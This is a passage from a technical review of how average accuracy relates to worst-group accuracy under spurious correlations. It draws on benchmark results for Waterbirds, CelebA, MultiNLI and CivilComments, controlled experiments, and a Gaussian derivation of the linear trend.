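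A model can fail on a minority group because its features carry too little information about the bird or the hair, or because its last layer, which combines those features, gives too much weight to the background or to gender. Retraining the last layer mostly fixes the second problem. The tighter fit after retraining suggests that average accuracy is a good guide to feature quality, and that much of the scatter in the original plots came from the last layer.

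In a separate experiment, the same researchers raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on CelebA from 44% to 89% by retraining its last layer. That gain is several times the spread among the top models in the survey, so a small difference in how two networks weight gender could easily reverse their ranking.

This result relates the average accuracy of the original classifier to the WGA of a new one, whereas Miller and colleagues compared two accuracies of the same classifier. It therefore concerns a different quantity from accuracy on the line, although it is sometimes taken as support for it. The researchers could train the new classifier only because they had group labels for some validation images, at most 532 on Waterbirds (133 per group) and 728 on CelebA (182 per group). A developer with such labels can use average accuracy to choose a network to retrain, but one without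 them has to deploy the original classifier, whose WGA follows the average much less closely.

Retraining weakened the fit on the other two datasets. R-squared fell from 0.7 to 0.2 on the X-rays and from 0.9 to 0.8 on FMoW. The X-ray dataset has no images of healthy patients with a drain, so the researchers could not build a balanced dataset and retrained on all the validation images instead.

### Twenty training methods on twelve datasets

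Yang and colleagues varied the training method and kept the architecture mostly fixed. They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA, the two text benchmarks, chest X-rays and clinical notes. The algorithms included ERM, group DRO, DFR and several methods for rare classes. Nearly all the image models were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and selected one for the final runs. They also varied whether group labels were available in training and validation. They trained over 10,000 models.

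In their scatter plots, WGA rises with group-balanced accuracy and with class-balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of the accuracies on each class. They call this pattern "accuracy on the line". They also report that WGA falls as worst-case precision rises, which they call "accuracy on the inverse line". Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any class.

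Plain average accuracy appears in neither list. By elimination, it belongs in a third set of plots, which covers metrics whose correlation with WGA varies by dataset. The appendix gives the main metrics for each algorithm, which allows a more direct check. The table below shows correlations with WGA calculated from those results, for 19 algorithms with group labels available in both training and validation.

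| Metric | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test average | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Group-balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Worst-case precision | 0.79 | −0.58 |

The two benchmarks give completely different results for average accuracy. The zero on CelebA is the relevant figure because the raw average is close to in-distribution accuracy only on that benchmark.

Even that zero correlation depends on two unusual algorithms, LfF, which had an average of only 81.1%, and MMD, which had a WGA of 24.4%. Without them, the correlation on CelebA is −0.79, so algorithms with a higher average tended to have a lower WGA. ERM and five similar algorithms had averages of about 95% and a WGA between 57% and 65%, while most of the others had averages between 91% and 94% and a WGA above 80%.

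This result is consistent with Miller and colleagues' conjecture, which covers only models trained with ERM. Many of these algorithms are designed to give more weight to rare groups or classes, and the researchers also selected hyperparameters by WGA. The result means that average accuracy is a poor way to choose between training methods on CelebA.

WGA correlates strongly with group-balanced accuracy partly because the worst group supplies a quarter of that average. On Waterbirds, the correlation between WGA and the mean accuracy on the other three groups is about 0.55, compared with 0.94 for the full average. On CelebA, again leaving out LfF and MMD, the mean on the other three groups stays between 92% and 95% for all 17 algorithms, while WGA ranges from 58% to 90%, so nearly all the variation in group-balanced accuracy comes from the worst group. The correlation between WGA and the mean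 on the other three groups is about −0.6.

The trade-off between WGA and worst-case precision also depends on the dataset. On CelebA, group DRO raised WGA from 62.6% to 89.0% but lowered worst-case precision from 76.4% to 61.5%, because a classifier that predicts "blond" more readily finds more of the blond men but also mislabels more people with dark hair. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised WGA from 69.1% to 78.6% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 70.9%, and the two measures are positively correlated across algorithms.

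Yang and colleagues write that earlier studies by Miller and colleagues and by Izmailov and colleagues found a linear correlation between worst-group accuracy and average performance. This overstates the result of Izmailov and colleagues, who found a clear line on FMoW but only a partial one on Waterbirds and CelebA until they retrained the last layer. Yang and colleagues also describe their own result for group-balanced accuracy as consistent with the earlier finding, although Izmailov and colleagues plotted the training-weighted average. A reader who relied on this summary could conclude that the model with the best average accuracy also has the best worst-group accuracy, which Yang and colleagues' own CelebA results contradict.

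### Differences that vary together

Models in a survey differ in many ways at once, so a developer cannot infer from a trend across them how a particular change that raises average accuracy will affect WGA. In Izmailov and colleagues' collection, the large ConvNeXt models have a newer architecture, more parameters and often more pretraining data than AlexNet or a small ResNet. Any of these differences could raise both average accuracy and WGA. The 22,000-class ImageNet even includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds.

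Pooling different kinds of models can also reverse a trend. In an invented example, three models pretrained on a small dataset have average accuracies of 95%, 95.5% and 96% and worst-group accuracies of 50%, 48% and 46%. Three others, pretrained on a large dataset, have averages of 97%, 97.5% and 98% and worst-group accuracies of 80%, 78% and 76%. A line fitted to all six points slopes upward with an R-squared of 0.77, yet within each set, models with higher average accuracy have lower worst-group accuracy. The pooled line would mislead a developer who could only use the small dataset.

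Tuning is another possible cause of the trend. Izmailov and colleagues used the same default settings for every architecture on a dataset, including a learning rate of 0.003, and noted that some vision transformers performed poorly with them. A badly trained model is likely to have low average accuracy and low WGA, so a few such models can make the trend look steeper and tighter. The learning rate may also affect the two accuracies differently. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Barsbey, 2025) links large learning rates to less reliance on misleading cues. If so, a single fixed rate could favor some architectures on WGA for reasons unrelated to their design.

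The 78 models on each benchmark also provide less evidence than 78 independent models would, because they include several sizes of the same architecture and many share pretraining data. The paper lists fewer than 78 combinations of architecture and pretraining, so some points are probably repeat runs. Two ResNets with the same pretraining are likely to make similar mistakes, so adding more of them is little help in predicting whether a new kind of model will fall on the line.

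## Surveys of text models on MultiNLI and CivilComments

Izmailov and colleagues compared only four pretrained language models on MultiNLI, versus 78 image models on Waterbirds. WGA rose almost linearly with average accuracy across the four. Yang and colleagues compared five language models on CivilComments but published only their WGA. Comparisons of training methods give better evidence on CivilComments, and among most of those methods, higher average accuracy went with lower WGA.

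### The six groups in MultiNLI

For MultiNLI, crowdworkers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true if the first was, one that might be true, and one that had to be false. An easy way to write the false one is to deny something in the original. In one training pair, the first sentence mentions two golf courses and the second says there is no golf course anywhere around. A classifier can therefore learn to treat "no" as a sign of contradiction without comparing the two sentences.

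This shortcut fails when the first sentence already contains the denial or leaves the matter open. In one entailment pair, a man realizes in the first sentence that a lawyer did not know something, and in the second that the lawyer had no idea. In one neutral pair, someone asks Drew in the first sentence whether he has raced a certain opponent, and in the second Drew replies that he never has.

The table shows the training counts that Idrissi and colleagues list. The last column gives each label's share among pairs with the same attribute value.

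| Label | Negation word | Training pairs | Share of all pairs | Share within attribute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | No | 57,498 | 27.9% | 30.0% |
| Contradiction | Yes | 11,158 | 5.4% | 76.1% |
| Entailment | No | 67,376 | 32.7% | 35.2% |
| Entailment | Yes | 1,521 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Neutral | No | 66,630 | 32.3% | 34.8% |
| Neutral | Yes | 1,992 | 1.0% | 13.6% |

In Liu and colleagues' results, the worst group was neutral pairs with a negation word, although the entailment group with negation was slightly smaller. This may be because a second sentence that denies something the first leaves open looks more like a contradiction than one that repeats a denial from the first.

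Worst-group accuracy can be measured more precisely on MultiNLI than on CelebA. MultiNLI's split is random, so its test set should contain about 1,200 neutral pairs with a negation word. At 68% accuracy on these pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 3.7 for blond men in CelebA.

The shortcut also adds little to average accuracy. Predicting "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears and "entailment" otherwise would be right on 38% of the training pairs, compared with 33% for always giving the same answer. A model with an average accuracy above 80% must get most of it from something other than these four words.

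### BERT and DeBERTa on MultiNLI

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a text model from 2018, and two sizes of DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. They also trained versions of BERT-Base with multilingual pretraining, with no pretraining, and with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The other runs in the table used no weight decay.

The last column shows the worst-group accuracy (WGA) predicted from each model's average accuracy, using a line fitted to the first four models on the probit scale.

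| Model | Average accuracy | WGA | WGA on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 66.3% |
| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| BERT-Base, multilingual pretraining | 80.5% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| BERT-Base, weight decay 1 | 81.4% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| BERT-Base, weight decay 3 | 74.5% | 43.0% | 52.3% |
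| BERT-Base, weight decay 10 | 63.5% | 23.4% | 35.7% |
| BERT-Base, no pretraining | 59.1% | 26.0% | 30.1% |

The R-squared for the first four models is 0.99, and each is within about a percentage point of the line. That is close to the precision in Miller and colleagues' conjecture, although four models from two families are very few. The worst group makes up only about 1% of the average, so counting it on both axes does not explain the fit. The multilingual model, which was not used to fit the line, also falls within a percentage point of it.

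The linear trend between average and worst-group accuracy fails for models trained with strong weight decay. At a weight decay of 3, worst-group accuracy is nine points below the line, and at 10 it is twelve points below. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, by contrast, changes in regularization moved models along the line. Few developers would deploy text models this weak, but the results show that a change in training can hurt the worst group far more than the average would suggest.

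The features of these models hint at the cause. The researchers trained a new last layer to detect the negation word instead of the relation between the sentences. The new layer's worst-group accuracy on this task was 83.6% for the ordinary BERT-Base, 94.4% with a weight decay of 3, and 94.9% with no pretraining, but only 68.3% for DeBERTa-Large. So the negation word was easier to read from the features of some weaker models than from those of the best one. The pattern does not hold at a weight decay of 10, where accuracy was 66.0%, but those features also carried much less information about the relation between the sentences.

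On MultiNLI, retraining the last layer on balanced groups to predict the relation itself raised worst-group accuracy by 7.7 points for BERT-Base and 1.9 points for DeBERTa-Base. The same procedure raised it by 45 points for a ResNet-50 on CelebA. How the last layer weights the features seems to account for much less of the failure on MultiNLI than on CelebA.

### Sixteen groups or four in CivilComments

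The usual version of CivilComments, from the WILDS benchmarks, has sixteen overlapping groups based on eight identities. Comments that mention none of these identities belong to no group but still count toward average accuracy. They make up about 60% of the training comments, so average accuracy and WGA are computed on partly different sets of comments. The four coarse groups, by contrast, cover every comment.

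Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, report an average accuracy of 92.1% and a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 58.6% for ERM on the sixteen CivilComments groups, a gap of 33.5 points. Because 88.7% of the training comments are non-toxic, a model that called every comment non-toxic would have nearly the same average and a WGA of zero.

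The choice of groups seems to matter more for robust models than for ERM:

| Groups | Source | WGA, ERM | WGA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coarse groups | Izmailov and colleagues | 61.0% | 80.4% |
| Sixteen overlapping groups | Jo and colleagues | 58.6% | 69.0% |

These figures come from different training runs, so tuning may explain part of the differences. But an eleven-point gap for group DRO is plausible, because a method can do well on all toxic comments that mention an identity, taken together, and still do badly on those that mention one particular identity. The coarse groups would hide this. However, the sixteen-group figure need not be lower for every model, because the coarse version also includes toxic comments that mention no identity, and a model could do worst on those.

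Yang and colleagues seem to have used a third version of CivilComments. They list 148,304 training comments, which is 1.37 times the 108,121 comments in the full training set that mention an identity. The ratio in the validation data is 1.36. Most likely they dropped the comments that mention no identity and listed each remaining comment once for every identity it mentions. That would help explain why their ERM average is only 85.4%, since the comments they dropped are less often toxic.

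### Which comments fail

ERM does worse on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones. Yang and colleagues report the average accuracy of their ERM model and the unweighted mean of its accuracies on the two classes, which was 79.2%. If the test set has the same share of toxic comments as the training set, the model was right on about 70% of toxic comments and 89% of non-toxic ones. Its WGA was 63.7%, much closer to its accuracy on toxic comments, so its worst group was probably toxic comments that mention a particular identity.

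With balanced sampling of the training data, the same calculation instead gives about 78% for toxic comments and 83% for non-toxic ones. The worst group could then be non-toxic comments that mention an identity. Two models with the same WGA may therefore fail in opposite ways, one by missing toxic comments and the other by wrongly flagging non-toxic ones.

Disagreement among annotators limits how high accuracy on CivilComments can go. A comment counts as toxic if at least half of the crowdworkers who rated it marked it toxic, so a different set of raters could easily have given a borderline comment the other label.

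Labeling errors mostly affect the toxic groups, because non-toxic comments are much more common. Suppose raters mistakenly marked 2% of the non-toxic training comments as toxic. Those would be about 4,800 comments, or 16% of everything labeled toxic. On test data with the same errors, a classifier that judged every comment correctly would score only about 84% on comments labeled toxic. With an error rate of 5%, it would score about 61%, close to the WGA of ERM. These rates are invented, but they show that modest disagreement among raters could explain a large part of the gap. Raters may also disagree more about some identities than others, in which case the worst group could be worst partly because its comments are the hardest to judge.

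### Language models and training methods on CivilComments

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on CivilComments with ERM. They chose hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy or, without group labels, by accuracy on the worse of the two classes.

| Model | WGA, chosen without group labels | WGA, chosen with group labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.6% | 66.2% |
| SciBERT, pretrained on scientific papers | 61.1% | 61.1% |
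| RoBERTa, pretrained on more text than BERT | 61.0% | 63.1% |
| DistilBERT, a compressed BERT | 51.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-2 | 14.7% | 14.7% |

Without the averages, we can't tell whether the models fall on a line when WGA is plotted against average accuracy. GPT-2's average could be close to BERT's even though its WGA is about 50 points lower. In this version of CivilComments, calling every comment non-toxic would give an average of about 82%, only three points below BERT trained with ERM. Changing only the selection rule shifted DistilBERT's WGA by almost eight points, more than the difference between BERT and RoBERTa.

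All of these models learned the task from the benchmark's skewed training data. A large language model that is only prompted has not been trained on that data for the task, so Miller and colleagues' conjecture does not cover it. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without training on them did not follow the usual linear trend, and a prompted language model might not follow it here either.

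The comparison of training methods by Yang and colleagues reports both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) for 19 algorithms with group labels available. The correlation between the two is about 0.35 on CivilComments and 0.56 on MultiNLI, but both correlations are mostly due to a few weak algorithms. Excluding the three algorithms with WGA below 55% on CivilComments changes the correlation on that dataset to −0.81, about the same as on CelebA after a similar exclusion. Excluding the two with average accuracy below 76% on MultiNLI lowers the correlation on that dataset to 0.13.

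Jo and colleagues list more recent results for twelve methods on CivilComments, and these look similar. The two methods with the highest averages, both about 92%, have the two lowest WGAs, about 58%. The other ten have averages between 82% and 91% and WGAs between 69% and 73%.

Using average accuracy to decide when to stop training also lowers WGA more on CivilComments than on MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues compared the model with the best average validation accuracy to the one with the best test WGA from the same training runs. Choosing by average accuracy lowered WGA by 13.7 points on CivilComments and 3.7 points on MultiNLI.

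### Why the four benchmarks should not be pooled

The next table uses training counts from Idrissi and colleagues to show how differently the four benchmarks are built. The second column gives the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, and the third gives the accuracy of guessing the most common label for each attribute value. The last two columns use normalized entropy, which is 1 when all values are equally common and 0 when only one value occurs.

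| Benchmark | One fixed guess | Guess from the attribute | Evenness of attribute | Evenness of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 95.0% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 85.1% | 85.1% | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| MultiNLI | 33.4% | 38.1% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| CivilComments (coarse) | 88.7% | 88.7% | 0.97 | 0.51 |

Waterbirds is the only benchmark where the attribute alone gives much higher accuracy than always guessing the most common class. On CelebA and CivilComments it gives no gain, because "non-blond" and "non-toxic" are the best guesses for every attribute value. On these two datasets, the attribute can change the best guess only when the other evidence is unclear.

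MultiNLI's attribute is unusually uneven, so Yang and colleagues treat attribute imbalance, not spurious correlation, as its main problem. They found that existing methods do little for this kind of dataset. Without group labels, no method raised WGA on MultiNLI by more than half a point over ERM, while the best method gained about 20 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA. This may be partly because several of these methods fall back on balancing the classes when they lack group labels, and MultiNLI's classes are already balanced.

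Results differ when methods use group labels. Group DRO raised WGA on MultiNLI from 66.8% to 76.0% in the same study, and Idrissi and colleagues found a similar gain. They suggest that group DRO does well on MultiNLI because the negation words help a classifier on only a small proportion of examples. The correlation is strong where it applies, since 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions. It looks weak across the dataset because 93% of pairs contain no such word. The term "attribute imbalance" describes the counts correctly, but the model's errors on the worst group may still come from a misleading cue.

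Each benchmark needs its own fitted line, because pooling them in one plot would hide these patterns. Of Liu and colleagues' four ERM models, the one for MultiNLI has the lowest average accuracy but the second-highest WGA. This combination reflects the difficulty of a three-way language task and the rarity of its shortcut, so it doesn't help a developer choose between two MultiNLI models.

Averaging WGA across benchmarks can also mislead. Idrissi and colleagues report a mean WGA of 80.5% for group DRO and 78.8% for a simpler method that cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. Without MultiNLI, the simpler method has the higher mean, at 82.2% compared with 81.3% for group DRO.

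## Controlled experiments that vary the strength of the spurious correlation

The four benchmarks differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether the spurious correlation itself disrupts the linear trend. A direct test has to strengthen the correlation while keeping the rest of the training data as similar as possible. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Accuracy on the Curve*, using small photographs of animals and vehicles. As they strengthened the correlation, their models' accuracies on common and rare kinds of image moved further from a straight line. They also compared six datasets and found that, in those with a spurious correlation, some models did better on the common images and worse on the rare ones.

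### 500 models on six datasets

For each dataset, Liang and colleagues trained 500 image classifiers with ERM, one for each combination of five networks, five learning rates (0.0001 to 0.01), five batch sizes (8 to 128) and four training lengths (1, 5, 10 or 25 epochs). The networks were three ResNets and two MobileNets (small convolutional networks designed for phones), all pretrained on ImageNet. The ranges came from AutoGluon, a software library that searches for a good model automatically, so the classifiers resemble what a developer would get from such a search.

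The researchers divided each dataset into a majority and a minority subpopulation. They tested every model on new images with the same subpopulation proportions as the training data, and on a second set with equal numbers from each subpopulation. The last column of the table describes the relation between majority and minority accuracy on probit axes.

| Dataset | Task | Majority and minority | Training data | Probit plot |
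|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoor, outdoor | 88% of cats indoors, 88% of dogs outdoors | Curved |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water, land background | 80% of each on the matching background | Curved |
| Modified-CIFAR4 V1 | Moves by air or by land | Vehicle, animal | 90% of "air" images are airplanes, 90% of "land" images are horses | Curved |
| PACS | Seven classes | Photo, cartoon | 1,200 photos, 600 cartoons | Straight |
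| OfficeHome | 65 classes | Product image, clip art | 3,965 product images, 800 clip art | Straight |
| Modified-CIFAR4 V2 | Moves by air or by land | Vehicle, animal | 4,500 vehicles, 500 animals | Straight |

The attribute helps predict the label only in the first three datasets. In the other three, the minority group is just rarer. Cartoons, for example, make up a third of the PACS training images, but knowing that an image is a cartoon does not help predict its class. The correlation in this version of Waterbirds is weaker than in the standard one, where 95% of the birds have the matching background.

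The paper describes its typical training mix as 90% majority and 10% minority, but those figures can't be exact for the first three datasets. If 88% of the cats and 12% of the dogs are indoors, indoor photographs can't exceed 88% of the total, and would be only half if there were as many cats as dogs. The percentages would make more sense if "majority" meant images with the usual label for their attribute, as it does in the paper's simulation. Under either definition, each subpopulation contains both labels.

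### A curve on both kinds of axes

The first plots in the paper show out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy. Both are mixtures of the same two numbers. If $M$ is a model's accuracy on the majority subpopulation and $m$ its accuracy on the minority, then with a 90/10 training mix

$$A_{\text{ID}} = 0.9M + 0.1m, \qquad A_{\text{OOD}} = 0.5M + 0.5m.$$

This overlap alone creates a correlation. If $M$ and $m$ were unrelated across models and varied equally, a line fitted to such a plot would still have an R-squared of 0.61.

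The overlap can also hide a drop in minority accuracy. Suppose one model scores 70% on the majority and 60% on the minority, and another scores 80% and 55%. The second model has higher in-distribution accuracy (77.5% versus 69%) and higher out-of-distribution accuracy (67.5% versus 65%).

Plotting $m$ against $M$ avoids both problems. Models usually do worse on the minority, so most points fall below the diagonal. They lie close to a single curve, which Liang and colleagues call a "moon shape", rather than scattering across that whole area.

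A straight line on probit axes looks curved when plotted in percentages, so a curve on percentage axes is not by itself evidence against accuracy on the line. For example, if the probit line has slope 1 and sits half a unit below the diagonal, majority accuracies of 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% correspond to minority accuracies of 51%, 63%, 78% and 97%. Minority accuracy rises by 1.2 points per point of majority accuracy between the first two values, and by about 2 between the last two.

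The probit plots are therefore the better test. The curve became a straight line on PACS, OfficeHome and the second version of Modified-CIFAR4. The curve remained on the three datasets with a spurious correlation, where the R-squared of a linear fit was much lower. So the trend was linear when one subpopulation was only rare, but not when the attribute also predicted the label. Miller and colleagues' result on satellite images fits this pattern, because the small regions there were also rare but not tied to a misleading cue.

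### Majority gains with minority losses

On the datasets with a spurious correlation, minority accuracy falls as majority accuracy rises among the weaker models. Past a turning point, which Liang and colleagues call a phase transition, the two accuracies rise together. The paper's project website, *On the Nonlinear Correlation of ML Performance between Data Subpopulations* (2023), warns that before this point a model with better aggregate performance may do worse on the minority.

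This downward stretch is the clearest evidence in the paper against a linear relation. The probit scale keeps the models in the same order on each axis, so it can't straighten a curve that falls and then rises.

This matters less to a developer choosing among well-trained models, which are probably past the turning point, where majority accuracy is a reasonable guide to minority accuracy. Quick screening runs are riskier, because the settings with the best early average accuracy could be those that do worst on the minority. The curve also appears among models trained for the same number of epochs, so it is not just a product of short runs. Liang and colleagues advise developers who use automated model search to plot the candidates' subpopulation accuracies before choosing one. Making the plot requires attribute labels for some test images.

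Izmailov and colleagues' survey of Waterbirds models shows a similar shape. Worst-group accuracy had little relation to average accuracy among the weakest models and rose with it among the rest. Their R-squared of 0.9 doesn't rule out a curve, since a line fitted to points spread evenly along the parabola $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1 has an R-squared of 0.94.

Their CelebA results fit less well. On the moon-shaped curve, accuracies should rise together among the models with the highest worst-group accuracy, but on CelebA the trend failed among those models. Something else probably limits the best CelebA models.

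### Strengthening the correlation step by step

MetaShift and PACS differ in much more than their correlations, so the comparison of six datasets can't isolate the cause. For the controlled test, Liang and colleagues built four training sets, all from the first version of Modified-CIFAR4. Each had 10,000 images, split evenly between the two classes (air and land). In each set, 6,000 images showed vehicles and 4,000 showed animals. The sets differed only in how the classes and attributes were combined.

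Given these totals, the number of airplanes determines the numbers of birds, cars and horses. The table shows some possible combinations, which are illustrations and not the researchers' own counts. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that labels every vehicle "air" and every animal "land".

| Airplanes (air) | Birds (air) | Cars (land) | Horses (land) | Accuracy from the attribute alone |
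|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 70% |
| 4,500 | 500 | 1,500 | 3,500 | 80% |
| 4,900 | 100 | 1,100 | 3,900 | 88% |

The curve of minority against majority accuracy bent more with each increase in the correlation. The amount of data, the class balance and the share of animals stayed the same, so they can't explain the change. The test images also stayed the same, so the change came from the models and not from a harder test.

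Because the totals were fixed, strengthening the correlation also reduced the number of birds and cars. The extra bend could in principle come from having too few examples of those two, whether or not the attribute misleads the model.

The second version of Modified-CIFAR4 helps separate the two explanations. It has the same four kinds of image and the same task, but animals make up 10% of each class. If the classes are equally common, birds are 5% of the training images in both versions. The relation was linear on probit axes in the second version and curved in the first, so rare birds alone don't seem to produce the curve. The comparison is imperfect because the other rare group is cars in the first version and horses in the second.

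Liang and colleagues also ran a simulation with logistic regression on 3,000 artificial examples. Some of the inputs depended on the label and others on the spurious attribute. They strengthened the correlation in two ways:

- They raised the share of examples whose attribute agreed with the label from 50% to 90%.
- They raised the number of inputs that carried the attribute from 10 to 50, while 100 inputs carried the label.

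Both changes made the curve bend more. The second made the attribute easier to detect without changing its association with the label, so the bend does not depend only on the strength of the correlation in the data.

The simulation is weaker evidence than the photographs, however. The curve disappeared once the models had finished training, and nearly all the models scored close to 100% on both subpopulations. Those scores are also hard to reconcile with the listed settings. With 100 label-carrying inputs, each with a mean of plus or minus 1 and a standard deviation of 10, a classifier using only those inputs would be right on about 84% of new examples.

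### Other networks, pretraining and training methods

On MetaShift, models with different architectures, learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths all fell on the same moon-shaped curve, so the shape probably does not come from pooling several kinds of model that each follow their own line. On Modified-CIFAR4, Liang and colleagues also trained networks from scratch and again found a moon shape, so ImageNet pretraining does not cause it.

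Another check used three subpopulations of PACS (photos, cartoons and sketches) with equal numbers of training images. The models' accuracies on the three formed a curved shape when plotted in three dimensions. The researchers conclude that a curve can appear without any imbalance in the training data. But the plot used ordinary accuracies, and on PACS the relation between two accuracies became straight on probit axes, so the three-way curve may well become straight on them too.

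In the last check, the researchers trained models on MetaShift using three methods for distribution shift instead of ERM. These were group DRO, invariant risk minimization (IRM), and VREx. IRM aims to learn features that let one final classifier work best in every part of the training data, and VREx penalizes differences in loss between those parts. All three produced moon-shaped curves.

The experiment doesn't establish that robust methods fall on exactly the same curve as ERM. Two methods can each produce a moon shape with one curve above the other, and the check covered only one dataset. If the curves were the same, robust methods would only move a model along the curve, and a developer could get the same result by tuning ERM. But in Yang and colleagues' results on CelebA, group DRO had much higher worst-group accuracy than ERM and lower average accuracy, which is hard to describe as movement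 along a rising curve.

### Mixing two models at random

It may seem natural that models with similar training should fall on a curve, but nothing in the arithmetic requires it. Liang and colleagues make this point with a thought experiment. Take two models, $A$ and $B$, from different places on the curve. For each image, flip a biased coin and use $A$'s prediction with probability $p$ and $B$'s otherwise. The expected accuracy on each subpopulation is then

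$$p\,a_A + (1-p)\,a_B,$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the two models' accuracies on that subpopulation. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight segment between the two points.

Suppose $A$ scores 70% on the majority and 60% on the minority, $B$ scores 98% and 90%, and a third model on the curve between them scores 84% and 55%. Choosing between $A$ and $B$ with a fair coin flip would score 84% and 75%, matching the third model on the majority and beating it by 20 points on the minority. Mixtures like this could reach any point between the curve and the segment joining $A$ and $B$, yet the trained models were well away from the segment.

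The argument also applies to models that fall on a probit line. On a line with slope 1 that sits one unit below the diagonal, one model could score 50% on the majority and 15.9% on the minority, and another 97.7% and 84.1%. Choosing between them by coin flip gives 73.9% on the majority and 50% on the minority, but the line predicts only 36% for the minority. Accuracy on the line and the moon shape are both patterns that training tends to produce, not limits on what a classifier can do. The coin flip is not useful as a robustness method, though, because $B$ alone does better than the mixture on both subpopulations.

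### From the minority subpopulation to the worst group

Worst-group accuracy could behave differently from the minority accuracy in these plots, because the minority subpopulation pools both labels. The Waterbirds classifier in the earlier worked example scores 99% on landbirds on land, 80% on landbirds on water and 60% on waterbirds on land, its worst group. If the two kinds of bird are equally common in the test, its minority accuracy is 79.5% when "minority" means all birds on land, and 70% when it means all birds on the wrong background. A second classifier that scored 85% on landbirds on land and 74% on waterbirds on land would also average 79.5% on land, despite being 14 points more accurate on waterbirds there. The paper's theoretical appendix links the gap between subpopulations to unequal accuracy on the two labels, which a pooled score partly hides.

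The 500 models are also much less varied than those in Miller and colleagues' collection, because they come from two families of convolutional network. Dense sampling of learning rates and batch sizes shows the curve precisely for these networks, but a new kind of model could lie off it.

The controlled test is a poor guide to CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, which were not among the six datasets. The test used classes of equal size and an attribute that was a good predictor by itself, and neither condition holds for CelebA or CivilComments. MultiNLI has balanced classes, but its negation words are rare.

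Other experiments have varied the strength of the correlation without plotting a large collection of models. *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, a 2024 theoretical paper with supporting experiments, studies how a classifier's performance depends on the strength of the correlation in training and in testing, and on how far apart the groups lie in the feature space. The simulation with extra attribute inputs also suggests that the strength of the correlation is one of several factors.

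A text experiment in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a LessWrong post, uses a perfect correlation. A language model was fine-tuned to separate code from prose on data in which all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. It then classified Spanish prose as code and English code as prose. Both cues fit the training data equally well, and the model used the one that was easier for it to learn. A curve for MultiNLI or CivilComments would therefore depend on how readily a language model learns negation words or identity mentions, as well as on how often they accompany a label.

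## Why models fall on a line or a curve

Simple linear models of classification can produce both the straight line that Miller and colleagues found on ordinary shifts and the curve that Liang and colleagues found on data with a spurious correlation. The pattern depends on how the classifiers in a plot differ. Majority and minority accuracy rise together if the classifiers differ mainly in how well they detect the core feature, but one tends to rise while the other falls if the classifiers differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature.

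### A Gaussian model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues derive the line from a deliberately simple model with two equally common labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Given the label, an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so its accuracy is

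$$\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore just the ratio of signal to noise in the classifier's score.

The shift replaces $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ with $\gamma\sigma$. It rescales the class means and the noise, and also moves the means in a random direction $\Delta$, a vector of length 1. Putting these values into the formula gives

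$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and the second is a classifier's distance from that line. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the second term is small as long as $\theta$ does not depend on $\Delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its size is at most

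$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\sigma\approx0.03$, the 95% bound is 0.14 probit units. With 100 dimensions it would be 4.3 units, which allows almost any result. The logistic and ridge regressions in the simulation fell on the predicted line, as did nearest neighbors and random forests, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

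Models fall on a line when the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier's weights. A spurious attribute violates this condition. In Waterbirds, going from majority to minority images reverses the part of the mean that encodes the background, so the shift points along the background direction. The classifier has learned from the training data to put weight on that direction. The second term is therefore large, and it varies with how much each classifier relies on the background.

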